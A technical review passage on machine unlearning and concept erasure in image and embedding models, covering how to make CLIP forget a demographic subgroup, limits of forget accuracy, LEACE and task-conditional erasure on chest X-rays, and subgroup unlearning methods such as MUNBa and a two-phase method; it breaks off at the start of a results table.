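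Whether a group should have a label at all is a separate question. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) give reasons for and against having image-tagging systems label social groups. Removing the tags for these groups avoids treating the boundaries between them as natural and fixed, and can reduce people's exposure to surveillance. But failing to tag a group correctly implies that its members do not deserve recognition, a harm that Katzman and colleagues call erasure. They suggest that the choice depends on the use. Developers of a social media platform might remove some tags to avoid stereotyping or demeaning people, while developers of image descriptions for blind users might decide that leaving groups out is worse than an occasional wrong tag.

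The label edits to CLIP have drawbacks from both points of view. They remove one of four labels but still sort everybody by age and gender, so young women receive a wrong label instead of none. A classifier that answered "none of these" for every young woman and left the other labels unchanged would treat young women quite differently, but it would have the same forget accuracy, parity gap and redistribution score.

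### What forget accuracy leaves out

Forget accuracy is still a common measure of unlearning. The survey *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (2026) lists several versions of it and describes classification with CLIP as a standard way to check whether a model has lost a concept. A model that labelled every photograph "young woman" would have a forget accuracy of 100% for young women, even though it could not tell them from anyone else.

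Low scores are just as hard to interpret. In one test in *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025), gradient ascent cut a classifier's forget accuracy on 100 categories to 1.5%. But retain accuracy was only 11.4%, compared with 76.0% for a retrained model, so the classifier was wrong about almost everything, including the categories it was meant to keep.

A model with zero forget accuracy can also still represent the forgotten category well internally. Gao and colleagues tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal features after unlearning. One unlearning method, which trains the network on random labels for the forgotten images, brought forget accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10, but the probe still recognised 92.5% of the forgotten category, compared with 94.0% in the original network. They also show that, under an idealised assumption about how a well-trained network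 arranges its categories, changing only the final classifier can make forget accuracy negligible without reducing retain accuracy. Prompt Erasure and Prompt Reweighting make this kind of change, since they edit CLIP's labels but not its photographs.

A probe's score also needs a reference for comparison. A probe on the retrained network recognised 77.4% of the category's images, although the network had learned nothing from them. Features learned from other categories can evidently be enough to identify a new one, so a high probe score alone doesn't prove that the deleted data still influences a network.

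The published measures don't show how often CLIP labels other people "young woman" after Refusal Vector. The recovered accuracies imply that CLIP mislabels about 5,820 of the 9,631 photographs in the kept groups. If all of these received the label "young woman", it would go to 60% of everyone else and 64% of young women, and would barely distinguish them. If none did, the label would be correct every time CLIP used it. Both cases fit the published measures, so Refusal Vector may have removed much more of the distinction than its forget accuracy suggests. Haruna and colleagues describe a single example, an old man's photograph that moved towards "young woman" under this method.

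A confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true group and a column for each predicted label, would show what these measures miss. The "young woman" column would show how often other people received that label under Refusal Vector. The row for young women would show which labels they received instead, which the redistribution score cannot show because it leaves them out. If Prompt Erasure had caused every young woman to be labeled "old man", the published accuracies, gaps and scores would all be the same as if every young woman had been labeled "old woman".

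Soon after CLIP's release, OpenAI researchers published such a breakdown by race in *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021), using crime and animal labels as Radford and colleagues had. CLIP put 14.4% of the photographs of Black people into the animal categories, compared with at most 7.6% for any other racial group. In an accuracy figure, each of these errors would have counted the same as confusing two neighbouring ethnic groups.

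For unlearning, the most useful comparison is with the same table for a retrained model. In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) found that a network retrained on CIFAR-10 without automobiles labels most of them "truck". To test how closely unlearning methods reproduce this, they measured the share of automobile pictures whose "truck" score looked like a real truck's. The share was 90% for retrained networks. Among methods that reach a forget accuracy of zero on CIFAR-10, it ranged from 7% for SalUn, which changes only the weights most relevant to the forget set, to 84% for a method they designed to imitate retraining.

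Their method moves the forgotten category's probability towards the most similar remaining categories. They found that removing the category and scaling up the other probabilities in proportion, which is roughly what Prompt Erasure does, gives a much poorer match to the retrained result. Prompt Reweighting also favours the most similar labels, so it may be closer to retraining than Prompt Erasure is, though nobody has tested this on CLIP.

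This result also bears on bias redistribution. If faces behave like vehicles, a classifier retrained without young women would probably also give most of them the label of the most similar group. Successful unlearning would then reproduce a shift towards "old woman", however unwelcome that is to the people in the photographs. Retrained models are an imperfect guide, though. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) cautions that the retain set may contain information related to the forget set and that different ways of retraining can give different models. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found little variation between the three retrained networks they used in most of their experiments, but most of their categories were objects, animals or digits, which have much clearer boundaries than "young" and "old".

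## Erasing a group attribute from embeddings

Refusal Vector edits the photographs' embeddings as well as the labels, so the mathematical theory of attribute erasure applies to it. Haruna and colleagues cite this theory to argue that no projection could have made CLIP forget young women completely, but it does not support their argument. However, there is a proof of a different conflict between erasing a group and keeping a model useful.

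### When linear predictors cannot find the group

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that embeddings satisfy linear guardedness exactly when every group has the same average embedding:

E[X | Z = z] = E[X] for every group z.

Here X is a person's embedding, Z is their group, and E stands for an average.

One half of the proof assumes that all groups have the same average embedding. A linear score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, so a group's average score is the score of its average embedding. Every linear score therefore has the same average in each group. If the loss is convex, replacing each person's score with their group's average cannot increase the expected loss, by Jensen's inequality. Because the group averages are equal, this replacement gives everyone the same score, so no linear predictor can do better than the best constant guess.

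The other half assumes that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess under cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. If two groups had different average embeddings, a small change to the weights would lower the loss below that of the constant guess, so the averages must be equal.

Groups with equal averages can still be easy to tell apart. Suppose an embedding were a single number, always 0 for women and equally often −1 or 1 for men. Both groups average 0, but the rule "anyone whose number isn't 0 is a man" is always right. If there are as many women as men, even a simple cut-off that labels everyone above 0.5 a man and everyone else a woman is right 75% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss.

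Belrose and colleagues doubt that anyone can block every non-linear predictor of the group without ruining the embeddings, unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, an embedding could contain the group in encrypted form.

### The closed-form eraser

Many edits would equalise the averages, including replacing every embedding with zeros. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear edit that does so with the smallest average squared change to the embeddings. It has a closed form, meaning that developers can calculate it directly from the data without trial-and-error training:

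r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the average of all embeddings. The calculation has three steps:

1. **Whiten.** Subtract μ and multiply by W, which rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction.
2. **Project.** Use P to pick out the part of the result that lies along the difference between the groups' averages.
3. **Unwhiten.** Multiply by W⁺ to reverse the rescaling, and subtract the outcome from the original embedding.

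Whitening matters when the numbers in an embedding are correlated. Suppose a person's first number is 1 or −1 at random, and the second is the first plus 1 for women or minus 1 for men. Women then average (0, 1) and men (0, −1). The simplest method, projection, removes the direction between these averages, which sets everyone's second number to 0. LEACE replaces the second number with a copy of the first, which removes only what gender added. Both methods move the two averages to (0, 0), but the average squared change is 2 for projection and 1 for LEACE.

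Belrose and colleagues tested the method on short biographies, using embeddings from the language model BERT. After they erased gender, a linear classifier's accuracy in predicting people's professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often it predicted their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the edited embeddings, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose again to 0.158. Linear erasure therefore does not ensure that a newly trained classifier will work equally well for both groups.

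### Does perfect erasure need averages at right angles?

In CLIP, the average embedding of young women and the average for everyone else have a cosine similarity of 0.929. Haruna and colleagues write that perfect linear erasure requires the two averages to be orthogonal (at right angles), a condition they attribute to Belrose and colleagues. They use this condition to explain why Refusal Vector left the "young woman" label in use. In their introduction, they also say they give a geometric proof, with a lower limit on the forget accuracy of any linear method, but the paper contains neither. In their later analysis, they call orthogonality only the "most favorable" case.

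The theorem has no condition on the angle. As before, μ_f is the average for young women and μ_r the average for everyone else. After a projection removes v, the direction between them, from every embedding, the difference between the averages is

(μ_f − μ_r) − ((μ_f − μ_r)·v)v = 0,

because μ_f − μ_r lies entirely along v. For example, the averages (5, 1) and (5, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.92, close to the figure for CLIP. The direction between them is (0, 1), and removing it turns both into (5, 0).

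The angle is also a poor measure of how hard a group is to erase, because it depends on where the origin is. Subtracting (5, 0) from every embedding in the example changes the averages to (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions, but linear predictors would work exactly as well as before.

Belrose and colleagues call this kind of projection Mean Projection and list it among earlier methods that guarantee linear guardedness. Refusal Vector uses the same direction, so it also equalises the groups' average embeddings for the photographs used to calculate that direction. It then rescales each embedding to length 1, which can separate the averages again. Suppose that after projection every embedding in one group is (1, 0), while the other group is split evenly between (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both groups average (1, 0). After rescaling, the second group's embeddings are about (0.71, 0.71)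 and (0.71, −0.71), which average (0.71, 0). A linear predictor trained on the rescaled embeddings could then use this difference.

Rescaling a photograph cannot change its label, though, so it does not explain why CLIP still labelled many young women correctly. A better explanation is that linear guardedness constrains average scores, whereas CLIP gives each photograph the label with the highest of four scores. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that choosing among several labels in this way can reveal the group. For example, one group might be at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and another at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with equal numbers of people at each point. Both groups average (0, 0), but a classifier can use linear scores to give each of the four points its own label, and that label always identifies the group.

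They also tried this on BERT embeddings of biographies from which they had erased gender. Classifiers with four to eight labels, trained specifically to expose gender, recovered it almost completely. The risk is smaller with only two labels. If the groups are equally large and no linear classifier can guess the group more accurately than chance, a two-label linear classifier must give each label at the same rate in both groups.

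Forget accuracy is the wrong test of attribute erasure because it can be high even when a classifier cannot tell young women from anyone else. The 64% forget accuracy that Haruna and colleagues measured on ViT-B/32 therefore does not show that perfect erasure was impossible.

Their other piece of evidence is the reversal when the strength of the projection, λ, goes above 1, which the formula produces with any embeddings. To see by how much the scores change, write a photograph's embedding as φ = φ⊥ + av and a label's as w = w⊥ + bv, where φ⊥ and w⊥ are the parts at right angles to v. Projecting both with strength λ multiplies a and b by (1 − λ), so the score becomes

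φ⊥·w⊥ + (1 − λ)²ab.

The table shows the result for a photograph and label with φ⊥·w⊥ = 0.20 and ab = 0.04, before any rescaling.

| Strength λ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1 − λ)² | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| Score | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

At λ = 3 the direction counts four times as much as in the unedited model. Rescaling preserves the symmetry around λ = 1, because the embeddings' lengths also depend on λ only through (1 − λ)². If the team had edited only the photographs, the factor would have been (1 − λ), so λ = 2 would have reversed the direction's effect.

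*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) proves a limit of the kind Haruna and colleagues announce, but for diffusion models, which generate images. If a concept is entangled with its neighbours, by the paper's own measure, no method can both erase it perfectly and leave the neighbours untouched. The minimum damage grows with the entanglement. This result is about what a model generates, so it doesn't set a minimum forget accuracy for CLIP.

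### A conflict that is proved

The proved conflict for embeddings arises when the attribute to erase is statistically linked to the task the embeddings are used for. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a hospital that shares X-ray embeddings so that others can train a diagnostic model, but wants to hide another fact about its patients, such as whether they have had a certain treatment.

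Suppose there are two groups, A and B, and a task with the labels 1 and 0. Let p_A and p_B be the share of each group with label 1. The association between group and label is β = p_A − p_B. Overall erasure means that the two groups have the same average embedding. Erasure within each label means that they have the same average among people with label 1, and also among people with label 0. If β is not zero, both can hold only if the embeddings lose all linear information about the task:

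1. Under erasure within each label, people with label 1 have the average embedding m₁ in both groups, and people with label 0 have the average m₀.
2. Group A's average is then m₀ + p_A(m₁ − m₀) and group B's is m₀ + p_B(m₁ − m₀), so the two differ by β(m₁ − m₀).
3. Overall erasure requires this difference to be zero, so m₁ = m₀, and by the theorem in *LEACE* no linear predictor can tell the labels apart better than a constant guess.

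For an example with β = 0.5, suppose 75% of group A and 25% of group B have label 1. The table gives the average linear score for each combination of group and label.

| Type of erasure | A, label 1 | A, label 0 | B, label 1 | B, label 0 | All of A | All of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within each label only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Overall only | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
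| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the groups' average scores differ by 0.5, but only because label 1 is more common in group A. Overall erasure removes that difference by lowering every score in group A by 0.5. Anyone who knows a person's label can then use the score to help guess their group. The scores in the last row don't help anyone guess the group, with or without the label, but they are also useless for the task.

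The scores in the second row also treat the groups unequally. He and colleagues measure performance with AUROC, the probability that a random person with label 1 scores higher than a random person with label 0. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose individual scores follow a bell curve around the averages in the table, with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the first row, AUROC is then 0.92 for every pairing of groups. In the second, it falls to 0.76 when the person with label 1 comes from group A and the other from group B, and rises to 0.98 when the groups are swapped. If the groups are the same size, pairs with the lower AUROC are nine times as common as pairs with the higher one, so overall AUROC falls to 0.83.

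He and colleagues describe their theorem as the linear counterpart of the known conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds when groups have different base rates. They also prove a version for non-linear predictors, in which embeddings that contain no information about the group but some about the task must reveal something about the group to anyone who knows the label.

A different eraser cannot avoid the conflict, but it can reduce other damage. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, designed SPLICE, which erases an attribute overall while exactly preserving the embeddings' covariance with the task label. In one test, they removed gender stereotypes about professions from Meta's language model Llama 3 8B but tried to keep factual gender, such as a waitress being a woman. Before erasure, a one-unit rise in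 a profession's factual link to men multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 19.0. That factor fell to 7.7 after LEACE but only to 13.4 after SPLICE, although both removed about the same amount of stereotyping.

That advantage applies mainly when the final classifier stays fixed. Holstege and colleagues prove that SPLICE and LEACE lead to identical predictions if a developer retrains a linear classifier without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Since SPLICE keeps the linear task signal and erases the group overall, the theorem implies that SPLICE leaves linear information about the group within at least one label whenever β isn't zero.

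He and colleagues therefore propose a task-conditional version of LEACE, which finds the difference between the groups' averages separately among people with label 1 and people with label 0. It then removes both directions with one edit, which the hospital can apply to new X-rays without knowing their labels. The groups' overall averages still differ, but on the data used to fit the eraser, only by β(m₁ − m₀), the part that the labels account for.

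### Tests on chest X-rays and faces

The medical test used 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube, which shows that the patient has had treatment. A pneumothorax appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, so β was about 0.77.

The table gives AUROC for RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. The two middle rows compare images of a pneumothorax, with or without a tube, to images that show neither. The row for patients with a tube comes from adding differences that the paper reports. The last two rows measure how well an attacker who knows the diagnosis can detect the tube.

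| Measure | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Diagnosis, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Diagnosis with a tube, linear model | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Diagnosis without a tube, linear model | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Tube detection, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube detection, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

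LEACE reduced the linear diagnostic model's performance by 0.176, while the task-conditional version reduced it by 0.042, a 76% smaller loss. Most of the loss from LEACE was among treated patients. The linear model had been better at detecting a pneumothorax in patients with a tube than in those without, probably because it partly relied on the tube as a cue. After LEACE, it was much worse at detecting one in patients with a tube. The neural network's performance dropped little under either method, since it could still use non-linear information.

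Neither method hid the tube well from an attacker with a neural network. Part of the remaining linear leakage comes from fitting the eraser on some patients and applying it to others. When the team fitted the erasers on the same embeddings it released, a linear attacker who knew the diagnosis scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483, close to chance, after the task-conditional version.

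After LEACE, the embeddings still clearly revealed information about the tube within each diagnosis, but an ordinary privacy check could miss this leakage. The best attacker using the embeddings without the diagnosis scored 0.804 at predicting the tube, while someone who knew only the diagnosis could score 0.886. An auditor who compared these two scores might conclude that the embeddings revealed nothing beyond the diagnosis.

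The other two models, BiomedCLIP and DINOv2, showed the same pattern. The task-conditional eraser cut the linear model's loss by about three quarters, from roughly 0.17 to 0.04. It also left tubes slightly easier to detect than LEACE did, by 0.023 and 0.025. Those differences were within the 0.0785 margin the team had set from the noise in its tests, but a margin that wide could miss a modest increase in leakage. Only 34 images per test round showed a tube but no pneumothorax, and these were the images that mattered most.

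The second test used CelebA faces and 85 pairs of attributes. In each pair, one attribute was the task and the other was the secret. The strongest association was between smiling and high cheekbones, at 0.684. The embeddings came from four general-purpose models, including CLIP ViT-B/32. After LEACE, a linear predictor scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as the theorem requires. On new faces, linear attackers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554 across the pairs, and neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903. Within each task label, between 91.5% and 97.3% of the original advantage over chance remained.

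Most CelebA pairs were only weakly associated, so erasure reduced the performance of linear models only slightly overall. Comparisons between people from different groups accounted for an average AUROC loss of 0.011–0.014 across all pairs and 0.031–0.039 in the most strongly associated third. The task-conditional eraser removed about two thirds of the loss for these strongly associated pairs. It made almost no difference for the middle third and was very slightly worse than LEACE for the weakest third. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant in the planned test after correction for multiple comparisons.

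The loss from erasure is fairly predictable. When associations are weak, this may be more useful to developers than the new eraser. Using only the original embeddings and a bell-curve calculation like the one in the example, He and colleagues explained 92% to 96% of the variation in this loss between pairs. A developer can therefore estimate the loss for a linear model before erasing anything.

Another recent approach separates the attribute from the task before erasing the attribute. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) first maps how much the concepts in a model's embeddings overlap, then edits the embeddings to reduce the overlap, and then applies an existing eraser. This raised worst-group accuracy (the accuracy for the combination of task label and attribute that the model handles worst) by an average of 21.89 points,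 with similar leakage. However, the proved conflict remains, because β depends on how common each label is in each group, and editing the embeddings cannot change that.

### How far the theorem applies to forgetting a group

He and colleagues wrote about privacy, but each part of their theorem resembles one of the aims of unlearning. Erasing the attribute overall is a kind of forgetting, the linear task signal corresponds to accuracy, and erasing the attribute within each label is a form of equal treatment. Their result is therefore a three-way conflict, though its definitions differ from those in the CLIP study. It concerns average linear scores rather than labels, and its version of equal treatment is close to equalized odds, not equal accuracy. The conflict disappears when the attribute and the task are unrelated.

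Age and gender are related in the photographs that Haruna and colleagues used. Women make up 68% of the people marked as young and 40% of the rest, which gives a β of 0.29. He and colleagues did not test this pair, but its β would place it in the most strongly associated third of the pairs they tested. If a developer erased age from these embeddings and kept a linear signal for gender, the average embeddings of young and old people would still have to differ among women, among men, or among both.

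The CLIP study, though, tried to forget young women, not age in general. With "young woman" as the attribute and gender as the task, β rises to 0.80, because every young woman is a woman but only 20% of the other people are. Hiding who is a young woman therefore conflicts strongly with recognising gender, but not necessarily with labelling the other three groups correctly.

According to *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025), an embedding edited to remove all information about an attribute, including non-linear information, can keep at most the information that the attribute did not already provide. If the four groups of age and gender were equally common, knowing a person's group would provide 2 bits of information. Knowing only whether the person is a young woman would provide 0.81 bits, so erasing that attribute would leave at most 1.19 bits about the group.

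A simple rule reaches this limit by labeling everyone in the other three groups correctly and giving each young woman one of those groups' labels at random, in proportion to group size. The label is then independent of whether someone is a young woman. Forget accuracy is 0%, retain accuracy is 100% and the retained-group gap is zero, although the CLIP study's parity gap would be 1.

Therefore, no theorem rules out combining complete forgetting with perfect and equal accuracy for the remaining groups. But the rule is very unfair to young women, 80% of whom it would label as men given CelebA's proportions. It also needs a classifier to recognise young women before scrambling their labels, so the system as a whole would not have forgotten them.

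## Training image models to forget a subgroup that resembles the rest

Haruna and colleagues edited CLIP's embeddings without changing its weights. Most unlearning methods change the weights by training the model further on the forget set, the retain set or both. This can reduce accuracy on retained data that resemble the forgotten data, a problem researchers call retain–forget entanglement. Young women and old women are probably entangled, since their average embeddings in CLIP are so close.

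*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) compared forget sets whose embeddings overlapped slightly, moderately or heavily with those of the retain set. Every method did worse when the overlap was high, some much more so than others. Researchers have since designed methods for high overlap, but they have mostly tested them on images of animals and objects.

### One kind of monkey in CLIP

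Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models*, tried to make CLIP forget marmosets but keep three other kinds of monkey. They assumed that the developer has none of CLIP's original training data and may have only a coarse label, "monkey", for the photographs. Their method has three stages:

1. Forgetting. They pick the layers that matter much more for the marmoset photographs than for the other monkeys, and train only those layers to lower the cosine similarity between marmosets and the label.
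2. Reminding. They train the model on the other monkeys, after adjusting those photographs slightly so that their features match statistics stored in CLIP from its original training. A running average of the weights limits how far the model drifts.
3. Restoring. They mix the new weights with the original ones, α·θ_new + (1 − α)·θ_original, and choose the α that gives the best accuracy on a small set of labelled images.

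The table gives accuracy before and after unlearning for the smaller of the two CLIP versions tested. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Forgotten | Forget accuracy | Accuracy on similar kept images | Accuracy on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmosets | 51.0% → 0.0% | 54.7% → 50.2% | 59.8% → 54.5% |
| Box turtles | 64.5% → 0.0% | 70.3% → 69.4% | 59.8% → 50.6% |
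| CIFAR-10 airplanes | 81.3% → 7.6% | 70.4% → 65.1% | 59.8% → 50.1% |
| CIFAR-10 trucks | 54.0% → 0.9% | 73.4% → 63.2% | 59.8% → 52.1% |

For CIFAR-10, the similar images are those in the other nine categories. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet's airplane images fell only from 53.6% to 49.8%, so it mostly forgot CIFAR-10's tiny airplane pictures rather than airplanes in general.

Gradient ascent also brought accuracy on marmosets to zero, but it cut accuracy on the other monkeys to 0.9%. The three-stage method avoids this because it trains on the other monkeys. Its largest unintended losses were outside the monkey classes. After CLIP forgot marmosets, its accuracy on ObjectNet, a separate test set of everyday objects, fell from 68.9% to 45.2%. A developer who used this method to make a model forget a demographic group could probably protect accuracy on similar groups, but only those represented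 in the reminding data.

The method would also need changes to run on the versions of CLIP that Haruna and colleagues used, because the reminding stage relies on statistics from batch normalisation layers, which CLIP's vision transformers do not have.

### When forgetting and preserving conflict

Training updates the weights in small steps. Each aim has a gradient, which here means the direction of change that improves that aim fastest. Gradient conflict occurs when the gradients for forgetting and preserving are more than 90 degrees apart, so that a step along either one makes the other aim worse. A related problem is dominance, where one gradient is so much longer than the other that it almost entirely determines the combined update.

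Wu and Harandi (2025), in *MUNBa*, treat the two aims as players in a bargaining game. If g_f is the gradient for forgetting, g_r the gradient for preserving and d the update, each player's gain is g_f·d or g_r·d. The method chooses the d, up to a fixed length, that maximises

log(g_f·d) + log(g_r·d).

By their lemma, some update improves both aims unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. To see why, suppose both gradients have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is c. Their average, d = (g_f + g_r)/2, gives each aim a gain of (1 + c)/2, which is positive unless c = −1. But progress can be slow. With c = −0.8, a step along d helps each aim only about 32% as much as an equally long step along that aim's own gradient.

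Once both gradients are scaled to length 1, the halfway direction is also the best one whatever their original lengths, because rescaling a gradient only adds a constant to its logarithm. The formula printed in *MUNBa* gives a different direction unless the gradients are at right angles, because the derivation in the supplement omits a factor of sin²θ, where θ is the angle between the gradients. This makes the weight on forgetting too small, and at angles above about 128 degrees the printed formula would make forgetting worse with each step. The lemma is unaffected, and the experiments may have used the correct weights.

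A larger limitation is that the lemma covers only a single small step. Wu and Harandi prove that, under suitable conditions, training approaches a Pareto stationary point, where no small change can improve both aims. But a model with very different weights, such as a retrained one, might be better at both. Reaching it could require steps that make the model worse at one aim, which this method avoids. The proof also does not guarantee a minimum amount of forgetting.

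One experiment used MUNBa to make CLIP forget selected breeds from a set of photographs of 37 breeds of cat and dog. With one breed to forget, accuracy on that breed fell from 52.2% to 2.5%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 60.1% to 59.4%. Test accuracy on the pets rose from 79.1% to 95.0%, mainly because the model was now training on pet photographs. Ordinary training on the kept breeds alone, with no forgetting step, also reduced accuracy on the forgotten breed to 2.5% and raised test accuracy to 91.1%. With three breeds to forget, the model still recognised 32.5% of the photographs of those breeds after MUNBa, down from 73.4%.

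The game has only one player for the whole retain set, so an update can improve average accuracy while harming one kept group. Giving each group its own player would not always solve this, because the lemma does not extend to three players. For example, three gradients of equal length that lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, add up to zero. The three players' gains from any update then add up to zero, so no update can benefit all three.

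### Forgetting first and repairing afterwards

In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) divide the retain set into an adjacent set, which resembles the forget set, and a remote set, which does not. In their main example, a network sorts images of 100 kinds of things into 20 broad categories. The forget set is aquarium fish, the adjacent set is the other four kinds of fish, and the remote set is the remaining 95 kinds.

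In the first phase, they raise the model's loss (its error) on aquarium fish while holding its loss on the remote set at the original level, L₀. The quantity to minimise is

−L_forget + λ(L_remote − L₀) + (μ/2)(L_remote − L₀)².

The multiplier λ grows whenever the remote loss is above L₀, so the developer does not have to guess the right balance. This phase leaves out the other fish, and accuracy on them falls to 0.1%.

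The second phase trains the model on the other fish. It removes from each update the parts that lie along the gradients for the forget set and the remote set, so the losses on those sets stay constant to a first approximation. But forget accuracy can rise even if the average loss stays constant. Suppose two forgotten pictures each have a loss of 4. If training changes these losses to 0.1 and 7.9, the average is still 4, but the model now labels one picture correctly.

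Cheng and colleagues therefore also penalise changes in how the losses are distributed. They sort the losses from before and after, pair them in order, and take the square root of the average squared difference. The result is the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is 3.9 in the example.

The table compares accuracy on test images. The DELETE method trains the model on the forget set alone, teaching it to reproduce its original answers with the forgotten label ruled out.

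| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 90.0% | 80.0% | 85.3% |
| Further training on kept data | 62.3% | 77.8% | 83.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 56.0% | 59.0% | 80.6% |
| MUNBa | 31.7% | 69.8% | 75.3% |
| SalUn | 3.0% | 34.9% | 71.8% |
| DELETE | 0.7% | 2.8% | 82.1% |
| Two-phase method | 2.3% | 78.2% | 81.1% |

An average over the whole retain set would hide most of the damage from DELETE. After DELETE, the model misclassifies almost every fish, but its accuracy across all 99 kept kinds is still about 79%, compared with 85% for the original model.

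The two-phase method is clearly the best at forgetting aquarium fish while staying accurate on other fish, but the two goals still conflict somewhat. Without the penalty on the distribution of losses, accuracy was 14.3% on aquarium fish and 87.0% on other fish. Adding the penalty lowered accuracy by 12 points on aquarium fish and 9 points on other fish. A simpler version, which protected all the kept data in a single phase, came fairly close to the full method, with accuracy of 5.0% on aquarium fish, 72.8% on other fish and 84.1% on everything else.

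Whether 2.3% is the right target depends on the purpose. A network retrained without aquarium fish still labelled 38.4% of the deleted training pictures "fish", because it had learned from other fish. In a similar test with dogs, a retrained network still labelled 62.8% of the deleted pictures "mammal". Cheng and colleagues aim for the lowest possible forget accuracy, which they consider suitable for removing undesirable content. For record deletion, their method would reduce forget accuracy far below that of the retrained model.

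### Forgetting only at the output layer

If the forgotten data have a label of their own, a developer can reach a forget accuracy of zero by changing a single number. An ordinary classifier computes a score for each label k,

z_k = w_k·φ + b_k,

where φ is the list of features the network extracts from the image, w_k is a list of weights, and b_k is a bias term that is the same for every image. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, subtract a constant from the forgotten label's bias term. The label's score then falls equally for every image, and with a large enough constant the model never chooses it.

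They call this edit BiasShift and use it to expose weak tests, not as a serious unlearning method. On CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy on one category from 93.2% to 0% and raised retain accuracy from 95.5% to 96.1%, slightly above the retrained network's 95.7%. It took less than 0.001% of the time needed for retraining. Retain accuracy rises because the model can no longer mistakenly give kept images the forgotten label. Prompt Erasure raised CLIP's accuracy on old women in the same way.

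Retraining also lowers the bias term of a forgotten category, so a low bias term is not by itself a sign of superficial forgetting. In each training step, the bias term of label k changes by −η(p_k − 1) if k is the correct label and by −ηp_k if it is not, where η is the step size and p_k is the probability the model gives to k. A label missing from the training data is never correct, so its bias term only goes down. BiasShift lowers the term much further than retraining does, which can reveal the forgotten category to anyone who inspects the weights.

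Zheng and colleagues also propose two methods that keep the forgotten label's bias term closer to the others. Both reach 0% forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 with little or no loss of retain accuracy. But they freeze the part of the network that extracts features, so they leave the network's internal representation of the forgotten category intact.

Lowering the score for a label does not work when the forgotten subgroup shares that label with kept data. Lowering the score for "fish" affects all fish equally, and the results for DELETE look much like this. Tests on subgroups are therefore harder to pass by suppressing an output, which makes them better than tests that remove whole categories for a developer who wants to forget some members of a labelled group.

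### Forgetting the background instead of the object

Unlearning can also remove the wrong thing. In *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied networks that had learned to rely on misleading cues. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, labels each picture as a waterbird or a landbird. The background matches the bird in 99.5% of the training pictures, so a network can do well by recognising water or land.

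When Kwon and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a network forget one kind of bird, it had trouble forgetting the birds on their usual background. A linear probe also became worse at identifying the background. The network had apparently lost some of its ability to detect the background and kept some of its ability to recognise the bird, which they call shortcut unlearning. Its accuracy on the birds it was meant to forget averaged 23.5% on a test set with both backgrounds equally common, but the published figures imply about 45% on one background and 2% on the other.

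Their method, CUPID, tries to separate the object from the cue. For each picture in the forget set, it moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss fastest and records the increase. Pictures the network learned through the easy cue tend to show small increases, so CUPID treats the 5% with the largest increases as pictures recognised by the object itself. It then finds the weights that matter most for those pictures, based on each weight's size and the curvature of the loss. Finally, it splits the overall forgetting gradient in two, using the part that lies along those pictures' average gradient to change the weights it found and the remainder to change the other weights.

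Only 0.5% of the pictures have an unusual background, so they can make up at most a tenth of the 5% selected. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the selection includes other pictures, but found that selecting 5% worked better than using stricter thresholds.

The table gives results on balanced test pictures. The other two datasets link human actions to places (BAR) and animals to surroundings (Biased NICO++).

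| Dataset | Forget accuracy, CUPID | Forget accuracy, next best method | Gap between backgrounds, CUPID | Retain accuracy, CUPID | Retain accuracy, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
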